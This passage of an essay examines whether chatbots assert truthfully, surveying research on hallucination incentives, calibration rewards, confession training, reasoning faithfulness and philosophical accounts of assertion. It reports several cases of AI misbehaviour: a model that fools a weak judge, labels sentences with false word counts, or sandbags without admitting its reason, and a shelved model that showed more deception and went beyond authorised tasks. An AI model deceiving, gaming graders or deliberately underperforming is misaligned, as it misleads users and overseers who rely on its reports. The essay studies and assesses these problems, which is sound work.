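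Liang and colleagues found that training on ratings raised the index considerably. The index compares a model's claims with its own probabilities, so a rise means that the claims matched what the model treated as likely less closely, whether or not it was right. Raters may well reward a confident "Yes, it's waterproof" when they can't check it. Asking models to reason before answering also increased some kinds of bullshit, especially empty rhetoric and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Comparing single claims with beliefs can't detect paltering, such as when a customer asks whether a watch is waterproof and the assistant praises its excellent strap instead.

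These experiments are the best support for the charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth. The original argument attributed this indifference to chatbots being text predictors. In the experiments, however, a model's claims followed its probabilities less closely after further training, so the indifference comes in degrees and depends on what developers reward.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that simple probes can detect signals of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The signals are concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers, about where truth probes tend to work best. Using a sycophancy probe and a truth probe together might show when a model agrees with a user's claim that it represents as false.

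In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Deception in the strict sense would require the model to have represented the truth. But people also use the word for any misleading behaviour, so the news reports don't establish which of Frankfurt's categories the model belonged to.

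### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

A model that writes out its reasoning makes claims about itself too, at least implicitly, since "I checked the opening hours, so…" presents the check as the reason for the answer. The claim is faithful if that reason contributed to the answer. When Qwen3-4B reached a verdict before writing out its sums, the sums may have shown how it got there, or they may have played no part in the verdict.

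The usual test is to add something to the prompt that influences a model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer choices in example questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

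Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2026) argue that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a clerk who recommends the Prado may have good reasons and also have seen a poster for it that morning, and omitting the poster doesn't make her reasons false. The hint tests therefore show more clearly that the reasoning is incomplete than that it is false.

Looking inside the model can sometimes decide between the two. The Anthropic study that found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined its arithmetic. For an easy square root, the model's internal steps matched the ones it wrote. In another problem, the model needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, and a user suggested a final answer. The model's features indicated that it worked backwards from that answer to get the intermediate value it wrote. In other cases, the model produced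 a value with no sign of having calculated it, which the researchers called "bullshitting", in Frankfurt's sense.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) takes a more general approach, using a probe that predicts a model's final answer from its activity during the reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a probe that could combine activity from many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with 88% accuracy. A simple linear probe reached 32%, barely above the 28% of a control probe trained on random labels. The control makes it likely that the better probe was reading the answer rather than solving the questions itself. If such a probe can read the answer long before the model states it, there is little reason to assume that everything written in between helped to produce it. The overall accuracy doesn't show how early the probe can read the answer.

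A direct way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models relied on their written steps heavily in some tasks and hardly at all in others. This is what one would expect if models write steps whether they need them or not. The answer has to depend partly on the steps when a model can't solve the problem without writing something down, but otherwise the steps may have no effect on the answer, and a user reading them can't tell which is the case.

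### What models know about sincerity

A model could fail to be sincere without understanding what sincerity requires. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without our believing it. But by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. *Assertion and Belief* uses Moore's paradox to test whether models understand this demand on speakers.

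The researchers took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind), "but that's okay" (coherent) and "but it isn't" (contradictory). They told models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and asked whether it made sense. They tested 12 models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, each with written reasoning on and off. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, Moore's kind less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. Only Haiku with reasoning departed from this order. Paraphrasing the odd sentences, or separating their two halves with other material, generally did not make the models more willing to accept them.

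The next experiment kept the words the same but changed the speech act. A teacher asks each student to read aloud the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed." Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because reading something aloud doesn't commit her to it. As controls, the researchers used the coherent sentence and a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet. The table gives the change in acceptance, in percentage points, from the ordinary setting to the classroom.

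| What Robin says in class | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

When models didn't reason, the classroom setting alone made them somewhat more lenient, but by far the largest change came, as it should, between asserting the words and reading them aloud. Most of the models judge the two differently, so they haven't simply memorised that a certain string of words is bad.

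The researchers then asked whether the judgement comes from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations, which differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was asserting anything. As speaker, each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As listener, it was given a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. A listener that reasons about speakers should consider only the situations in which, as speaker, it rated Robin likely to say the sentence.

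Most models gave different answers as speakers than as listeners. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim, but a feeling keeps her from believing it. For example, she has read an inspection report showing that a glass walkway is safe, but she still expects the glass to give way. As speakers, most of the Qwen models, all the Gemma models and Haiku would have her say that the walkway is unsafe, which follows her belief rather than her evidence. They would never have her say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." As listeners, though, they treated that sentence as one she might well say.

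With reasoning on, models acting as listeners accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, the range was 2% to 34%. Listener and speaker agreed about every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and setting. Some of the errors may be the speaker's. The study counts the sentence about the walkway as sensible, since Robin has grounds for both halves, so the models did better as listeners than as speakers in that case. Either way, the models weren't using the same standard in both roles for what a speaker may say.

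The researchers also analysed 1,741 pieces of written reasoning. Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of theirs. When the prompt gave no background, the models stated a rule about assertion or the paradox and immediately answered "No" in 70% of the pieces. In the walkway case, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time. None of the reasoning went from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They rightly treat the written reasoning as further behaviour that may not reveal what caused the answers, and the mismatch between speaker and listener supports their conclusion without it. They tested only one type of sentence, in English, and larger commercial models may do better.

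All these questions were about Robin, so a model could answer them all correctly and still tell a visitor that a closed museum is open, just as people who know what honesty requires are sometimes dishonest. A closer test would have the model make the claim itself, ask whether it believes the claim, and compare both the claim and the answer with the output of a truth probe.

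## Training models to say only what they have grounds for

A chatbot that output only what it represented as true would still mislead people whenever it had picked up a claim on poor evidence or none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

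Engineers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, attribute hallucinations to the way developers train and test models. If they are right, developers could make models guess less by scoring tests differently.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

The argument relates producing true statements to recognising them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones chosen at random. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

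g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where g is the share of the model's own output that is false, m is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model can't answer "I don't know". The model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true dates, which make up half the test, so m is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the birthdays the model produces. The actual rate is 364 out of 365.

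A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but people seldom write that, so its δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gives the statements it accepts too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would bring it closer to the training text and improve its score. A model that matches its training text well will therefore state birthdays about as often as people do, including birthdays it has no information about. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so removing errors from the text would not solve the problem.

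Pretrained models give more false answers when more of the facts in their training text are rare. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the share of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models hardly ever get Spain's capital wrong, because it appears constantly. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

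Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing publications, even though real ones usually appear in several places, such as an author's website and other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They also stress that the theorem applies only to pretrained models. A system that used a calculator and a list of questions with their answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore remove hallucinations, and we still need to explain why it hasn't.

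### Scores that give silence no credit

Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing and might earn a point. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would on average score

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so it would do better to say "I don't know" and score 0. When errors are free, the same answer gains 0.6.

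| Chance of being right | Average score, errors free | Average score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In general, a penalty of L makes an answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above t = L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for that threshold, which is a slip.)

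Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that training on human ratings can add to the pressure to guess, because a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than admitting ignorance.

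*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would lead, scoring −0.46 per question to o4-mini's −2.10, though both would do worse than a program that always said "I don't know".

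Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can take it into account. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit, it stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. They then tested four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated penalties of 3 and 9. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but they were still overconfident and answered too often, so all scored below zero.

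The experiment also shows how ranking models by accuracy can discourage an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company that competed on accuracy would have a reason not to adopt it. When the test stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Outside tests, though, a chatbot has to judge the stakes for itself, because users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, and a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong acronym.

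### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model doesn't get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and all the other models at maximum.

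| Model | Month of test (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model that answered 70% of the questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong about 18% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra got more facts right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. But a model can be capable without guessing often. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on both this factual test and the firm's overall index, with a guessing rate of 11%.

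The incentives have also begun to change. The index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 10% of its weight to factual accuracy and 5% to not hallucinating. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and could guess a quarter of the others correctly. If it always guessed, its accuracy would be 70% and its guessing rate 100%, so it would earn 7 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. If it declined whenever it didn't know, it would earn 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating, for a total of 11. The index still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November despite its guessing rate, because the other 85% of the weight goes to other measures.

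### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also put the penalty into training, where an ordinary verifier rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and rewarded it with

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

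If an answer is 60% likely to be right, a model that states a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it claims to be certain, it scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. In general, a model that honestly states a confidence of *p* scores *p*² on average, so it can also raise its score by finding an answer more likely to be right.

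Another common scoring rule, which uses logarithms, also rewards honest confidence but lacks this second property. If Damani and colleagues had added it to the reward for correctness, the honest 60% answer would have earned about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a gap of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, which the model had not been trained on, the gap was 0.40 before training.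 Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21, which is still far from good.

A model can have a small gap between its confidence and its accuracy without having grounds for each answer. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 62% would have no gap, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. The trained model did only moderately better than that. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident about the right one 69% of the time. Kalai and colleagues add that a perfectly calibrated model could hallucinate constantly if it gave each false answer a confidence of 0. For calibration to keep a model from giving such answers, developers would have to add a rule for when it should stay silent.

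*RL-ARC* (2026) modifies the reward to also use the confidence a model expresses while it reasons, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a reward based on entropy. All these methods need training questions with checkable answers, so what a model learns about the limits of its knowledge has to carry over to questions that nobody can check.

### Confessions

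OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. After replying to a user, the model is instructed to write a confession, in which it lists what the reply should have achieved, judges whether it did, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the reply, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

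In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. In its confession, it reported that the letter did not meet the requirement.

The reward model that grades confessions also makes mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly will usually be the easier way to score well. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. Lying about the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that used a trick can easily point to it, and a judge can easily check, so an honest confession should succeed more often.

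OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a deliberately weak judge, which graded both the replies and the confessions on tasks like the chef's letter. The model learned to fool the judge in its replies, but its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for the argument when the fault is easy to point out. A model can't confess a mistake it doesn't realise it has made, and OpenAI found that most of the faults it failed to confess came from such confusion.

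Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including any in which the model followed its instructions. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its faults. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made the model much more likely to admit a fault on most tests, but less likely on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason for doing so.

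A model can also confess too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, although nobody had trained it to invent them, and to promoting itself on 7 of 40. Two Qwen models did this at most once in 40. Some of the confessions about citations may have been correct, because ordinary models do invent them. But a model that readily agrees it has a fault would look honest in a test that counted only admissions.

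OpenAI presents confessions as a way to monitor models, and they work better for that than for making a chatbot truthful to its users. Someone who reads only the chef's letter still sees "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest report from the reply even more strictly. An add-on to the network writes the report and is inactive while the model writes its reply, so training the add-on can neither damage nor improve the reply.

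### Tying each claim to evidence

Another approach restricts the replies themselves. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, starts from the fact that pretraining data don't mark which sentences are true. Even training only on true text would not ensure true output. From "The Prado closes at eight on Saturdays" and "The Prado closes at seven on Sundays", a model might produce "The Prado closes at eight on Sundays", which resembles both sentences but doesn't follow from them. Bouyamourn's theorem shows only that a model's most likely sentence isn't guaranteed to be true, not that it is usually false.

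The remedy is a condition that Bouyamourn calls evidential closure: every output must be synonymous with a claim for which the system has evidence. Formally, the system outputs the sentence *x* that maximises

f(x | C, P), subject to V̂(R(x)) = 1

where f is the model's probability, C the training text and P the prompt. R(x) is the state of the world that *x* describes, and V̂ is 1 if the system's evidence says that this state obtains. A system that meets the condition is faithful. It is also factual if its evidence is correct, so a museum chatbot with an outdated leaflet could be faithful and wrong.

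To meet the condition, a system has to learn about the world, learn which sentences describe which states of it, and learn which sentences mean the same thing. Bouyamourn also suggests a simpler procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, in which a language model generates candidate sentences and a checker discards any that don't paraphrase the evidence. The evidence can be a set of documents or sensor output.

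The condition is too strict for ordinary conversation. If the evidence is that the Prado closes at eight and that it is now nine, the system cannot tell a visitor that the museum is closed, because that sentence paraphrases neither piece of evidence. A looser rule would allow whatever follows from the evidence, but the checker would then have to recognise valid inferences as well as paraphrases. Either way, the guarantee is only as reliable as the checker, which in practice may be another language model. The language model inside such a system still generates text without regard to the evidence, so any disposition to stick to it belongs to the system as a whole.

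Evidential closure does not require that the user be able to see the evidence. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) adds that requirement for high-stakes matters such as health, law and public debate. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can offer a certificate that the public can inspect and contest, for example a set of cited records and a computation that others can check. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

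Jülich takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that people may assert a mathematical claim only if they can give a construction that establishes it. For Brouwer, lacking a proof of a claim does not justify asserting its opposite, and even "either this is true or it is false" needs support. "Asserted" therefore means that a claim has enough support under a published standard at a given time, and the status can change as the record changes. Suppose a voter asks whether the council has voted to close a library. Even if a model were 97% confident and well calibrated, its answer would still be "Undetermined" without the minutes of the meeting or something equivalent. If the minutes supported "Asserted", a resident could contest that status by producing a record of a later vote.

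Jülich also argues that the third answer is necessary. If a system answered every question in some area with yes or no, and always with a sound certificate, running it would settle every question in the area. So where some questions have no available proof or record either way, a system that can only answer yes or no must sometimes answer without a sound certificate. A confidence threshold, by contrast, is a setting that a developer could lower to make a chatbot seem more helpful.

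Under this rule, much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as an adequate certificate. A chatbot could cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, and most users wouldn't check. Even so, unlike a confidence score of 97%, a certificate gives critics something specific to dispute.

### Estimating truth instead of imitating speakers

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain what it observes, where a language model imitates it. One part, which they call a world model, would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories:

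P(y | D) = Σ P(y | T) · P(T | D)

where y is a statement, D the data, and the sum runs over the theories T. A sentence on a web page would count as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the system would have to work out why.

Suppose ten travel sites say that a museum closes at eight, while the museum's own notice says seven. A model that imitates text will tend to answer "eight", since ten of the eleven sources do. But suppose the travel sites all copied a single guidebook, and that such guidebooks are right 90% of the time and official notices 99%. Suppose also that seven and eight are the only possible closing times, and equally likely before considering either source. The guidebook favours eight by 9 to 1 and the notice favours seven by 99 to 1, so the combined odds are 11 to 1 in favour of seven, which leaves about an 8% probability that the museum closes at eight.

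This would directly address the problem Bouyamourn identifies, because the system would estimate truth separately from what people are likely to write. It would also replace the rater's approval with fit to the evidence. But no computer can list all theories of why people write what they write, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and an approximation can assign high probability to a false claim. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't present a finished system to test against a chatbot.

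Bengio and colleagues want the system to have no goals of its own, so that it can't pursue dangerous ones. That would make it safer, but it would also mean the system had no intention of changing anyone's mind. A Scientist AI that put the chance of an eight o'clock closing at 8% would be more like a very good instrument than a clerk who tells a visitor to hurry.

### Whether a trained habit is a commitment

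A truthfulness commitment is a disposition to say only what one has grounds for, and to correct or withdraw a claim when shown it is wrong. A disposition produced by training can still qualify. Parents teach children honesty partly through praise and disapproval, and we don't conclude that honest adults are only imitating honesty. It matters more whether the disposition holds in new situations and whether what the model says depends on the evidence.

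OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge shows that a model trained to be honest in one kind of text can still be dishonest in another. The same network learned to fool the judge in its replies and to admit it in its confessions. Such confessions are very useful to an auditor, but they don't make the model truthful overall. The researchers had set up the rewards to produce this result, so it doesn't show that confession training generally leaves replies dishonest.

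GPT-5-mini's behaviour looks similar but is easier to excuse. It declined most questions it couldn't answer until the instructions removed the penalty for wrong answers, and then it guessed. Quiz contestants do the same, and nobody takes their guesses as sincere assertions. The worry is a model that guesses like this when an ordinary user asks it a question, and the guessing rates roughly measure how often that happens.

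Some training does carry over to situations it didn't cover. *Split Personality Training* cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test had them make the choices themselves. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. These tests measured misconduct rather than unsupported claims, but if honesty works the same way, teaching a model why it should stay within its evidence may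 achieve more than training it on quizzes.

Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found both training that carried over and training that didn't. Given both accounts, developers can't safely infer a standing disposition from good results on the kind of question they trained for.

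Saying "I don't know" more often isn't enough either. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on reactions about competence changed how often models said "I don't know" and how often they stopped after being told they were wrong, although it taught them nothing about the questions. A model may therefore decline to answer because of how it represents its abilities in general, even when it has good grounds for the answer.

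These methods do least to give a model the disposition to correct itself. Calibration rewards score an answer once, before anyone has objected, and a confession doesn't retract the reply for the user who received it. Rewarding models for backing down could teach them to abandon true claims as readily as false ones. So training has produced something that resembles a truthfulness commitment in limited settings, most convincingly where a model's stated confidence tracks its chance of being right. To find out whether a model has more than that, researchers could have it make both true and false claims, then challenge the false ones with sound evidence and the true ones with only repeated insistence that they are wrong. A model with the full disposition would withdraw only the false claims, even on subjects and in kinds of conversation that its training never covered.

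## Who answers for what a model says

Suppose a clerk and a chatbot each tell a visitor that a museum is open on Mondays, and he finds it shut. If he goes back to the clerk, she has to explain herself. She can show him the leaflet she relied on, or admit the mistake and apologise, and if she keeps getting it wrong she may lose her job. The chatbot may apologise too, but it loses nothing by doing so, and it may give the same wrong answer in its next conversation. Training might one day give a model a reliable habit of withdrawing false claims, but answerability also depends on what other people can demand of the model.

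### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Many philosophers explain assertion by its rules. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list the main candidate rules: a speaker may assert something only if she knows it, only if she believes it, only if she has justification for it, or only if it is true. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion. A clerk who lies that the museum is open on Mondays has still asserted it, which is why the visitor can blame her. Other accounts, including Brandom's, emphasise the speaker's commitment to defend the claim or withdraw it.

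These obligations help knowledge spread. If the visitor tells a friend about the opening hours and the friend doubts him, he can refer her to the clerk, who then has to give her reasons. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this epistemic buck-passing. Schlangen (2025) argues in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* that this fails when the source is a chatbot, because the visitor then has nobody to pass the challenge to.

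A rule of assertion binds only people who take part in the practice, just as the rules of chess bind only players. Some philosophers think a speaker takes part only if she understands the rules or intends to commit herself to them. Others think people must be able to hold her to the rules. Theories that define assertion by the speaker's attitudes, or by its effect on what both sides take for granted, needn't require either condition. Schlangen claims only that the argument from answerability works for theories based on commitments or rules. Someone who thinks asserting is just expressing a belief can accept that a chatbot asserts things and still deny that it answers for them.

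### Whether a sanction has to hurt

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to be capable of assertion. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its outputs are supposed only to be probable. Further training for correctness, or for keeping to the sources provided, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second requirement.

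As Williams and Bayne explain the account, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility is bad for her. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and human ratings shape its behaviour in training. To show that this isn't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button a certain number of times to report wrong readings. It responds to its reputation, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

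Whether an agent meets the last condition depends largely on what counts as caring. Suppose an agent needs a colleague to give it access to a server, but its bad reputation gets in the way because the colleague has stopped believing its messages. If caring about something means steadily pursuing it, this agent comes close to meeting the condition. If caring requires feelings, it may not, and we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

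Schlangen puts the demand for consequences more bluntly: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The consequences can be as mild as annoyance or as serious as loss of freedom, but there must be a lasting individual with reasons to care what happens to it. A chatbot is software that its owners maintain and can restore from a backup. Schlangen therefore says it produces only assertion′ (assertion prime), which can make a hearer believe something but doesn't entitle them to believe it.

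This overstates what the hearer lacks. If a chatbot has been right about opening hours 99 times out of 100, the visitor has good grounds for believing it, as he would with a reliable clock. He does lack a speaker who owes him reasons. But not every assertion can need a possible penalty. A dying woman who names the man who robbed her is asserting something, although she will not live to face any consequences. Schlangen could reply that she has lived her whole life among people who held her to her word. That reply is reasonable, but it makes belonging to the practice more important than the threat of punishment.

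Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that present models can assert, but bases the argument on respect for the hearer. Respect here is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. It needn't involve admiration, since a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook. A cooperative speaker gives this kind of weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation. The argument then runs as follows:

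- People pass on knowledge by assertion, in the central cases, through cooperative speech, so a system that can't speak cooperatively can't assert.
- Cooperative speech requires respect for the hearer.
- In a joint activity, respect demands respect in return, because a partner who benefits from it and gives none is free riding.
- We don't owe present language models such respect.
- So they have none for us, and they can't assert.

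The argument doesn't rely on models having no beliefs or intentions, so it is harder to dismiss as a quarrel over words. But the definition of respect requires only a disposition, and Kwon's experiments with messages about a birdhouse found that models represent what a user wants and often act on it. Someone impressed by that evidence could reverse the argument and conclude that we do owe models something. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that the disposition alone creates an obligation. Almotahari needs a further reason to think that a model's disposition isn't genuine.

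### Proxies, make-believe and toddlers

Williams and Bayne argue that flatly denying that chatbots assert anything leaves their behaviour unexplained. Chatbots defend their answers, explain them and take them back. People also object to a false sentence in an answer but not to one in a story they asked for, as if only the answer presented something as fact.

One explanation is that somebody else asserts things through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she voices is his. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot usually isn't speaking for anyone in this way, since nobody at the company chose the sentence. The idea works better for a police department that endorses in advance every traffic fine its system issues, but few general-purpose chatbots have that kind of endorsement.

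They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only transmits someone else's words, and a chatbot does more than that. A proxy who is free to choose the words makes her own claims about what the other person thinks, so she needs the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to let chatbots do without.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. Mallory also connects this game with the use of scientific instruments, so people can still learn something from it. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. They think the difference is more substantial, since the chatbot has more of what it takes to be a speaker.

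Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She only partly understands her words, knows little about other people's beliefs, and has no reputation for accuracy. But she can learn from a parent who tells her that what she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne call what she does proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. They think chatbots make proto-assertions too, but with a different mix of abilities. For example, chatbots follow the norms of assertion much better than toddlers do. The thermometer with the button doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't explain or defend a reading.

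The proto-asserter view describes chatbots' abilities more convincingly than the proxy view or make-believe does, but it is less helpful about responsibility. When a toddler's answer misleads someone, her parents sort out the consequences, and as she grows up people hold her to more and more of what she says. Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter leaves open who fills the parents' role, and whether the chatbot could ever take over that responsibility as a child does.

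### A speaker who will be there tomorrow

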